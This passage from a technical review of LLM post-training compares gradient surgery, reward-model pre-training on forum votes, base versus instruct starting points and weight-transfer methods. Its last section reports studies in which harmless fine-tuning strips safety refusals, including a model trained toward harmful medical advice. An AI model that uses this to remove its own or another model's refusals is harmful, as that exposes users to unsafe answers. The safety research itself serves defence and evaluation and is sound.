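adjusted gradient for A = gradient for A − [(A · B) / (B · B)] × gradient for B

Here A · B is the dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching components and adding the results. In the example, the mathematics gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the chat gradient becomes (1.2, −0.6), so neither conflicts with the other task any longer. The model takes the combined step (2.7, 0.9).

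The original method treats all the model's parameters as one long list. Modular gradient surgery, which Cai and colleagues introduce, checks for conflicts separately in each component of the network, such as the attention block in a given layer. A conflict in one component then doesn't restrict learning in the others. The extra calculation took under three minutes in a training run of about 30 hours.

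In this table, the overall average also includes tests of instruction following, general knowledge and logic:

| | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: overall | Llama: mathematics | Llama: chat | Llama: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat → mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Simple mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
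| Surgery on the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Modular surgery beat simple mixing by 4.5 points overall on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. It also beat the better of the two sequences on each model, by 2.9 and 2.3 points. The Qwen model did better on chat than the chat-only model but lost about a point in mathematics. Most of the improvement came from gradient surgery in general, since the modular version led the older one by only 0.7 and 0.1 points.

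With instruction following as a third task, simple mixing did much better on Qwen. It averaged 44.6, compared with 45.0 for modular surgery and 40.3 for the better three-stage sequence. On Llama, modular surgery still scored well above simple mixing, 32.6 to 27.3.

Other teams' results with simple mixing vary. In *Omni-Thinker*, training on the four fields in the best order scored 6.2% higher on average than mixing them all. But Bhaskar and colleagues found that an equal mixture of chat and mathematics improved performance on both. They started from a Llama model that had already been through SFT, and kept only mathematics problems that a model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so most groups of sampled answers would have contained both successes and failures for RL to learn from.

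## Reward models first trained on broad preference data

Reward models are language models too, and they can also be trained on general preferences before specialised ones. Developers often have only a few thousand comparisons of the kind they need, while public websites have millions of votes on answers to many kinds of questions. Training on those votes first helps a reward model learn from a small, specific set of comparisons. There is much weaker evidence that it helps when the specific set is large.

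### Preference model pre-training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on specific preferences. The Anthropic team took the training pairs from public records of what people had approved or rejected. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers with different numbers of upvotes. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, and Wikipedia 1.4 million pairs of passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

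The loss for each pair was:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that people would pick the better answer. It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.05 when the better answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores three points lower.

Askell and colleagues added a second loss to the ranking loss, training the model to predict the text of the better answer token by token. This mattered because with the ranking loss alone, preference pre-training helped when task-specific pairs were scarce, but with more pairs the model did worse than one that had skipped it. They suspect that ranking alone teaches shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its length.

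Askell and colleagues used both losses to fine-tune models of up to 52 billion parameters on summaries, commonsense completions and five kinds of moral judgement. With 500 task-specific pairs, general preference training beforehand clearly improved accuracy in models above about a billion parameters but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. They also report that the general training often improved a model's final performance, though their task-specific datasets usually contained no more than tens of thousands of pairs.

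They also found that a model trained to rank answers by upvotes may have to unlearn that ranking if the later task needs a different one. To reduce this problem, they replaced each ranked pair with two simpler comparisons, in which the better answer was preferred when labelled "good" rather than "bad", and the worse answer when labelled "bad" rather than "good". This change improved later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

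An artificial experiment supports their explanation. The team put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and pre-trained models on versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. It then fine-tuned each model on the original order. Models pre-trained on versions with more swaps learned more slowly, and with enough swaps they did worse than a model with no pre-training. Broad preference training can therefore harm later fine-tuning if its preferences conflict enough with the specific ones.

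### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a much larger scale at Alibaba in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using only the ranking loss.

StackExchange was chosen over Reddit and Quora after a separate 7B model was trained on 800,000 preference pairs from each forum. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the StackExchange model reached 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site did almost as well, at 83.3%. A wide range of topics may therefore matter less than voters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

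The effect of more training depended on what the test measured:

- **Adversarial tests** contain well-written answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The loss fell steadily with more data in models of every size.
- **Objective tests** have answers that can be checked, as in mathematics and code. The 72B model improved on all six, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none.
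- **Subjective tests** record which answer people or GPT-4 liked more. No model kept improving with more data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the last result to style. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More training corrected this bias, and that correction can lower a model's score on a test whose judges like long answers. But style is not the whole explanation, because controlling for length and formatting made little difference on the expert-labelled test, and scores there did not improve with training either. Spotting mistakes was the skill that models reliably learned from this kind of preference data.

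The team then fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three public preference sets, with and without the WorldPM stage. The table averages the published 72B results by type of test and shows the difference the stage made, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Fine-tuning set | Objective | Adversarial | Subjective | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | +5.2 | +3.4 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
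| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | +3.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The benefit on objective tests shrank to less than a sixth of its original size as the specific fine-tuning set grew. The 7B model's benefit started smaller but shrank less, from 2.6 points to 2.1 and then 1.6. The three sets also differ in content and quality, so size may not explain the whole decline. Fine-tuning on random portions of one set would have been a cleaner test of the effect of size.

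Fine-tuning also caused some forgetting. Before it, WorldPM chose the answer that had no factual error about 90% of the time on one of the adversarial tests. After it, the 72B model scored between 79% and 85%, close to the models that had skipped broad preference training.

### The same starting point in Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA tried WorldPM when it was choosing a reward model for Nemotron-Cascade. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it and the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the same 82,000 pairs. The WorldPM version was ahead early in training, but the instruct version caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench:

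| Starting model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.15 | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.08 | 97.77 | 86.40 | 93.78 | 98.36 |

More than three quarters of the gap comes from Chat Hard, which includes flawed answers written to mislead the judge.

This agrees quite well with Alibaba's results on the same test. In Alibaba's 72B experiments, the WorldPM start led by 94.5 to 92.9 on the average of the four RewardBench categories after 7,000 pairs, trailed by 92.6 to 93.0 after 100,000 and was level after 800,000. At 100,000 pairs, close to the size of NVIDIA's set, it was also behind on Chat Hard. Its remaining advantage was on other tests, such as recognising correct answers to MATH problems, where it scored 78.2 against 72.8. NVIDIA might have seen a benefit with a harder test of correctness.

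Like Alibaba, Askell and colleagues saw an early lead turn into a deficit when they pre-trained with the ranking loss alone. Adding the imitation loss might have prevented the deficit.

However, NVIDIA did not compare broad preference training with none. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's general post-training, which very probably included preference data, whereas WorldPM appears to have started from the base model. The result therefore suggests that training on 15 million forum votes prepared a reward model no better than ordinary instruct training did.

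These experiments suggest that broad preference data mostly replaces specific data. It can save a developer with 7,000 comparisons from collecting many more, and it shortens training, but it adds little for a developer who already has several hundred thousand. In terms of the four-version test, the head start is large, but a negative interaction cancels most of it. Some gains on objective tests remained with 800,000 pairs, so the final level can also rise.

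### Reward models for code, law and individual users

Developers of specialised reward models have continued to start from general ones. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained theirs on more than 110,000 general preference pairs, then on more than 350,000 pairs about code. The code pairs cover speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, began with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model already trained on general preferences, and fine-tuned it on about 52,000 pairs of correct and incorrect programs. They then used different rewards to train two Qwen3 base models with RL. These are the average scores on four coding tests:

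| Reward during RL | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| General reward model, not tuned on code | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Software tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

A reward model trained only on general preferences was a poor guide to correct code, but further training on code made it better than the software tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a filter that assigned zero reward to code with invalid syntax. CodeScaler also beat earlier reward models by an average of 2.7 points on general and reasoning comparisons, so specialising did not weaken its broader judgement. But the table can't show how much CodeScaler benefited from starting with general preference training. Measuring that would require a second reward model that started from plain Qwen3-8B and was trained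 on the same code pairs.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks and concluded that general preferences hardly transfer to law, but its scores favour broad training more than this suggests. The general Skywork model that CodeScaler started from chose the better legal answer 78.1% of the time. When the team trained the same type of reward model from Qwen3-8B on legal pairs, it scored 68.4% with 6,000 pairs and 73.0% with 39,000. These lower scores may partly reflect the quality of the legal pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled. The next step would be to fine-tune the Skywork model on the legal pairs, but Huang and colleagues started all their own reward models from ordinary Qwen models.

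Training on broad preferences helps least when the specific preference conflicts with them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that used remembered facts about them with answers that did not. They chose the personalised answer in 45.0% of 291 comparisons, but a general Skywork model chose it in 81.1%. The model's choices matched people's only 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have achieved by always choosing the answer that was not personalised. Fine-tuning would have to undo that bias first, as with the scrambled rankings in the 2021 experiment. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that even the best general model predicted individual users' preferences with less than 76% accuracy.

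### Scoring answers and writing them

Askell and colleagues argued that a model which struggles to recognise good answers will also struggle to produce them, so improvement at scoring answers should predict improvement at writing them. Results from Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba give this some support. They trained two 72B reward models on in-house preferences, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO. With the WorldPM version, QwQ-32B scored 64.5 instead of 56.6 on an in-house coding test and 78.1 instead of 73.5 on creative writing. In this case, broad preference training helped the language model indirectly, by improving the scores it learned from.

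How well a reward model judges answers is only loosely linked to how well it trains a language model. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually gave poor results in RLHF, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily give the best results. The legal results show a larger gap between judging answers and helping a model produce good ones. Earlier researchers had made language models substantially better at legal tasks using the source from which the 6,000 legal pairs were drawn, yet a reward model trained on those pairs was worse at judging legal answers than Qwen3-8B was when simply prompted to judge them.

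The same data can also change a reward model much more than a language model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training both, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 pairs that taught a preference for harmful medical advice. On legal questions, the reward model then scored the harmful answer higher 97% of the time. The language model gave the harmful answer the higher probability 15% of the time before training, 42% after SFT and 70% after DPO. These measures are not quite equivalent, because a score is the reward model's actual output, while a language model may never write either answer. But the difference is a reason not to assume that language models forget or resist new preferences to the same degree as reward models.

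Unlike a language model in RLVR, the reward models in these before-and-after comparisons learned from fixed pairs and never had to find a good answer by sampling. A loss of entropy therefore could not have held them back as it might hold back RL. They are most similar to a language model that specialises by imitating a fixed set of answers.

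## Supervised domain training that starts from a base or an instruct model

Most organisations specialise a language model by training it to imitate a fixed set of answers or by continuing its pretraining on text from their field. They usually start with a model that someone else has released, and many developers release both a base model and the instruct model they made from it.

An instruct model differs from its base model in having had SFT as well as general preference training. According to *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went through extensive SFT and then fairly light RLHF. If an instruct model specialises better than its base, the SFT may account for the whole improvement. Comparisons of base and instruct models measure only the combined effect, because they lack the SFT-only starting point that Ai2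 used for Olmo 3.

### The same domain data from two starting points

*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model built from Qwen3, compares fine-tuning a small base model with fine-tuning its instruct version, each with and without continued pretraining beforehand. Starting from the instruct model gave better results only on coding. Results on the other tests were similar, so any initial advantage the instruct model had there was gone by the end of training.

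The developers suggest, as a guess, that general post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and that later fine-tuning can bring them out just as well. If so, an instruct model would keep its lead after fine-tuning only where post-training had taught it something new, as it may have done in coding.

They also measured entropy on mathematics prompts intended for RL. It was 0.19 for the model trained from the base and 0.15 for the one trained from the instruct version, a gap they thought they could manage by adjusting the RL settings. But only the instruct model had continued pretraining before the measurement, which could explain some of the difference.

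The amount of domain data also matters. *How Important is Domain Specificity in Language Models and Instruction Finetuning* (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of older, smaller models on finding relations between terms in biomedical text. With full training sets, the instruction-tuned versions did about as well or slightly better. With only a few examples, they did consistently better, whether the instructions were general or biomedical. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so a model can get this advantage without preference training. Broad training also helped reward models most when specific data was scarce.

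### The 20% failure rate in code training

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports a "catastrophic failure" rate of 20% when training starts from an instruct model and 0% when it starts from a base model. Sivapiran and Uddin trained five pairs of models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on programming solutions that the models had generated themselves. For working code, the preferred answer was a solution that passed its tests, and the rejected answer was one that failed. Each model learned to imitate the preferred solutions and was then trained with either DPO or BoNBoN, a similar method that also includes imitation.

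Sivapiran and Uddin don't define catastrophic failure or give a threshold for it. The 20% rate fits one instruct model in five, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, whose code-quality score fell from 0.60 to 0.37 out of 10. Its score was already very low, while the other four instruct models started between 3.35 and 7.59. The base version of CodeLlama had a proportionally larger fall on HumanEval, from 3.0% to 1.2%, or about three problems out of 164, but the 0% rate evidently doesn't count it. The two failure rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often either kind of start goes wrong.

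The full scores are more useful. These are the HumanEval results before training and after SFT followed by DPO:

| | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 56.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 39.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 33.5 | 34.1 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.3 | 43.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

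The base models gained 2.9 points on average and the instruct models lost 1.1, an interaction of −4.0 points. Nearly all of that interaction comes from Llama-3, the only general-purpose model of the five. In the other four pairs, code training hardly changed the average, whether it started from the base or the instruct model. The instruct models still finished ahead in every pair, by 22.4 points on average.

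The instruct models finished behind the base models on MBPP, a test of basic Python problems. Llama-3's base version rose from 63.0 to 69.0 while its instruct version fell from 64.6 to 63.0, so the negative interaction was larger than the instruct model's head start. CodeLlama's base version already led its instruct version slightly, by 55.6 to 54.8, and training widened the lead to 60.8 against 53.7.

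The result was different again for code quality, which an AI judge rated on readability, style, explanation and similar qualities. After training on examples of these qualities, the Llama-3 instruct model rose from 5.42 to 6.53 out of 10, while the base model stayed at 0.03. No base model finished above 1.5. The general stage made the later learning possible, because a model that can barely respond to a request has little for this training to refine.

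Sivapiran and Uddin emphasise relative improvement, which averaged 28.8% for base models and 4.9% for instruct models on tests of whether the code worked. Relative improvement exaggerates gains when the starting score is very low. For example, CodeLlama's base model improved by 75% in code quality when its score rose from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10.

Practitioners often choose an instruct model for convenience. The circuit-design project used one because good ones were freely available. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), which adapts models to German medicine, follows an earlier medical project in starting from instruct models. However, it describes the best order of training stages as an open question with conflicting findings.

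*Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* also reports that a reasoning model adapted less well to the field than an instruct model did. It attributes this to heavy RL, which it argues leaves a model less able to change. The two kinds of model also differ in their training data and in how they answer, so the result is not clear evidence of rigidity. Even if heavy RL is the cause, the finding may not apply to the much lighter preference training in an ordinary instruct model.

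### What an instruct model can lose

An instruct model has general habits that a base model lacks, and domain training can damage them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, fine-tuned three small instruct models separately on five kinds of material, including business and law, with about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs for each. The table shows average scores before and after plain SFT:

| | Domain questions | General questions | IFEval |
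|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 10.6 → 12.8 | 68.0 → 61.5 | 31.2 → 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.3 → 15.1 | 46.0 → 36.8 | 51.2 → 49.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 11.6 → 17.1 | 52.5 → 31.5 | 55.5 → 53.4 |

The law data did the most damage to Phi-4-mini. Its score on legal questions rose from 10.3 to 16.2, but its score on general questions fell from 52.5 to 17.0. The same data lowered the Llama model's score on general questions by only 3 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed for any of the models, so they seem to have lost the ability to give good answers more than the knowledge behind them. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals in the same way.

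Much of the loss came from how the models imitated the answers. Li and colleagues had each model rewrite the domain answers in its own style, combined the rewrites with the originals, and added on-policy distillation with the unmodified instruct model as the teacher. With this method, Phi-4-mini scored 21.6 on domain questions and 43.2 on general ones, better than with plain SFT on both. A developer who sees heavy forgetting when fine-tuning an instruct model can therefore try changing the training method before abandoning that model.

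These losses alone don't favour starting from a base model. A base model has no general assistant habits to lose, but it would have to learn them before or after the domain training.

Another concern is that general post-training makes a model lose some domain knowledge before specialisation begins. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) tested this by truncating sentences from research papers just before a technical term and checking how highly each model ranked the missing word. After "the use of an Experience", for instance, a model that knows reinforcement learning should rank "replay" near the top.

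Sharma and colleagues found that base models generally did better than their chat versions across six model families and four academic fields. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral did much worse, while those of Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen2 model lost little and sometimes improved. Chat models are trained to hold a conversation rather than continue a text, which may lower their scores even if they have lost no knowledge. Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so the gap might disappear with the first few thousand domain examples.

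### Training the base model and transferring the change

Developers can also use both versions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, train the base model on the domain data, work out how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the instruct model:

new weights = instruct weights + (domain-trained base weights − base weights)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.52 in the instruct model. Domain training lowers the base model's weight to 0.47, a change of −0.03. Adding that change to the instruct model's weight gives the new model a weight of 0.52 − 0.03 = 0.49, so the instruct model acquires the domain change without being trained on the domain data.

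The same sum can be written another way:

new weights = domain-trained base weights + (instruct weights − base weights)

Read this way, it adds general post-training to a model that has already specialised. Chat Vector, an earlier method, used this version to give conversational skills to a Llama 2 model after continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese. The two formulas give the same model, so the order of general and specialised training makes no difference here. In ordinary training, the second stage starts where the first ended, so it may take a different path.

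The method assumes that a change learned in one model will have much the same effect in the other. Wu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the two sets of weights are so similar. They measure the gap as:

gap = sum of |base weight − instruct weight| / (sum of |base weight| + sum of |instruct weight|)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap averages 0.016, which means a typical difference is about 3% of a typical weight. But those small differences are enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee that the transfer will work.

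To test it, they trained two models on one set of coding data and two sets of mathematics data, with at most about 2,000 examples in each. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. These are the average scores in the field each model trained on:

| Model and data | Instruct model, untouched | Trained directly | Change transferred from base |
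|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, code | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LIMO mathematics | 74.5 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenR1 mathematics | 74.5 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 50.9 | 41.5 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMO mathematics | 56.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenR1 mathematics | 56.8 | 54.6 | 58.0 |

Direct training lowered the instruct models' scores on the tasks they were trained on by 4 points on average. Transfer improved on the original model by only 0.6 points, so its main benefit was avoiding this loss. A smaller Llama model trained on 1,000 medical examples showed the same pattern.

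Wu and colleagues suspect that an instruct model's ability to follow instructions interferes with learning new material. Another possible explanation is that the small set of outside examples was worse than these models' earlier training data, which already included a lot of mathematics and code. The tests also had a 4,096-token limit, so a model that had learned to write long solutions could have reached the limit before finishing.

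In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) used adapters to continue the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 17,000 Portuguese oil-well drilling reports. For each model, they trained one adapter on the instruct version and another on the base version, then attached the second to the instruct version. They tested the models with questions about excerpts from drilling reports and scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

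The transferred adapter did better for both models at all five checkpoints. With the directly trained adapter at full strength, both instruct models scored lower than with no domain training. The researchers think training on raw reports interfered with the models' ability to answer questions.

They then adjusted the strength of the adapter with a multiplier, λ:

new weights = instruct weights + λ × domain change

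The transferred adapters worked best at partial strength. Qwen's score rose from 68.8 at full strength to 71.9 with λ at 0.3, and Llama's from 63.2 to 68.5 with λ at 0.4. Guerra and colleagues chose the best settings using the test questions, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. BERTScore also doesn't measure whether an answer is factually correct, which matters a great deal in drilling.

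Starting from an instruct model worked well when the training data resembled the task. Adapters trained directly on the instruct models with questions and answers about drilling scored 75.7 for Qwen and 75.5 for Llama, well above any result from training on raw reports. Adding a little of the transferred change raised Llama to 76.0 but did not help Qwen. The case for training the base model first is therefore strongest when an organisation has many documents but few worked examples.

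Other developers blend whole models. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, got its best result from a weighted average of the specialised model (80%) and Google's Gemma 3 instruct model (20%). The blend recovered some of the general ability lost in training on Tajik. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) applies a similar idea to general training by scaling down the change in weights from base to instruct. This made models better at learning from examples in a prompt but somewhat worse at following instructions. The improvement is a sign that instruct training makes models more rigid, although learning from a prompt differs from learning through fine-tuning.

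### Why imitation can overwrite what RL taught

Later SFT may be especially damaging to what a model learned through RL. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with SFT and with RL, using the same learning rate and amount of data. SFT changed the weights in every layer much more than RL did.

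Many of the SFT changes were unnecessary. When the team undid a random half of them after training, the average score fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. Undoing half of the RL changes lowered the score from 35.5 to 29.9. In a second experiment, they discarded a random half of the gradient at every training step, which lowered the final score by 0.7 points for the SFT model and 4.2 points for the RL model.

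Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL makes small changes, most of which matter, while SFT makes large changes, many of them redundant. If SFT comes second, its redundant changes can overwrite the small ones that RL depended on. They present this as a hypothesis and add that if RL made the larger updates, it might instead make the model forget what it learned from SFT. The size of the updates is only part of the explanation, since RL also trains on the model's own answers.

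Their remedy was to protect the RL changes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by alternating RL and SFT had an average score of 34.0. Freezing the parts of the network that RL had changed most, so that SFT could not alter them, raised the score to 38.4. Applying SFT only to tokens the model predicted with low confidence raised it to 39.2, and doing both raised it to 40.0. These results fit the hypothesis, but both measures also limit overfitting to the SFT examples, which could have raised the scores even if SFT was not overwriting the RL changes.

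The RL in these experiments rewarded correct mathematics, so the work doesn't directly show that domain SFT erases human preferences. But it makes that outcome plausible, because RLHF is also RL and developers often add a KL penalty to keep its changes small. *RAFT* offers some indirect support, because on SmolLM3-3B the method that forgot less than plain SFT also moved the weights about 13% less far from the original instruct model.

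### Putting domain data into pretraining

A team that can afford to pretrain a model can also introduce the speciality before any general post-training. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that its developers first tried continuing to train finished base models. They found it difficult to improve medical skill without losing general ability, particularly when the base model's pretraining had ended with a falling learning rate. The problem can therefore arise without an instruct stage.

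In March 2026, researchers tested how much the timing of domain data matters. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. In some runs, up to 5% of the tokens came from a small collection about chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs, repeated up to 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection.

Models trained on domain text early were better at predicting unseen text from the field after fine-tuning, and forgot less of the general text. Prediction loss improved modestly, by between 0.8% (chemistry) and 2.0% (music). These models had already learned more about the field when fine-tuning began, so they needed less adjustment. Models that were first trained on domain text late still did worse when general text was mixed into fine-tuning, a common way to reduce forgetting.

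Early exposure worked best for material unlike ordinary web text. It could do harm when the dataset was very small, because a long pretraining run repeated the same few million tokens until the model overfitted.

None of these models had general preference training, so the experiments can't show whether it would have protected them in the same way. The experiments do suggest that a model forgets less when it has less left to learn at the end. Early preference training could help for the same reason if it brings a model closer to its later task, as DPO seemed to do in *Tülu 3*.

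## Whether safe behaviour survives later harmless fine-tuning

Domain training erodes a model's refusals more easily than its ordinary skills. How many refusals the model loses when the training data is harmless depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning that updates every weight removes the most, while training small adapters or using RL with verifiable rewards usually removes fewer.

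Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets meant only to make models more useful, then tested them on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, did slightly less damage.

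Both models had been through RLHF, so preference training did not make their refusals permanent. It may still have helped, but the researchers had no version without RLHF to compare. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

### What 100 harmless examples can do

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar test on newer models. They took the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and gave some copies extra SFT on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. They also trained a Llama version with DPO on safety preferences. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca examples, either changing all the weights or training a LoRA adapter. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer:

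| | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama + safety DPO | 0 | 67.0 | 67.9 | – | – |
| Qwen instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
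| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The DPO model gave no unsafe answers before harmless fine-tuning, but 66.96% of its answers were unsafe after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000. The models with extra SFT showed a similar pattern, so learning from preferences instead of imitation gave no obvious protection. However, the DPO model was trained on safety preferences, not general ones. The plain instruct models are closer to general preference training because they had only their developers' post-training. Their refusal rates also fell sharply.

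Extra safety training helped surprisingly little. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the models trained on 256 extra safety examples started 6 or 7 points safer than the plain instruct models but ended up less safe. Training on 10,000 examples left Llama somewhat safer than the plain version but made no clear difference to Qwen.

The adapters made a much larger difference. After 100 examples, both plain instruct models were at least as safe as before. The protection weakened with more data, especially for Llama, but Qwen still gave unsafe answers to only 9.1% of the requests after 5,000 examples.

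General ability declined less than refusals in the short runs. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 examples lowered the Llama instruct model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 and Qwen's from 74.3 to 69.7. After 5,000 examples, however, Llama scored 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so it had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals. Llama's 14-point drop after only 100 harmless examples suggests that this fine-tuning was harsher than a careful developer would choose, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to the effects of gentler training.

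A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Ten brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example runs. The repair did not restore Llama's general knowledge, and one version of it lowered the score on a test of yes-or-no questions from 66.5 to 55.8. Guo and colleagues report no test of whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, so a developer who adds a short safety stage after specialisation should check for this.

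### Knowing that a request is harmful without refusing it

Guo and colleagues explain the quick loss and quick recovery by distinguishing knowledge from its use. A pretrained model already represents what makes a request harmful, and safety training mostly teaches it to refuse when it recognises such a request. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this link between recognition and refusal, which they call routing, but leaves most of the recognition in place.

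One piece of evidence comes from reading the model's internal activity layer by layer, just before it writes the first word of an answer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, support for words that begin a refusal still grew through the later layers, as it had before fine-tuning, but support for words that begin a helpful answer grew earlier and went higher.

The researchers also made the fine-tuned models begin every answer with an apology. Without changing the weights, this reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. A fixed opening can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so the ability to refuse must have survived. It is less clear whether the models still used their recognition of harm, because an apology might lead to a refusal whatever the request.

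In another experiment, copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. The model converts the final layer's activity directly into next-word probabilities, so copying it should restore almost everything wherever the damage is. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is better evidence that the damage lies late in the network.

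They also measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a small change in one direction:

change in refusal behaviour ≈ ½ × sharpness × (size of the weight change)²

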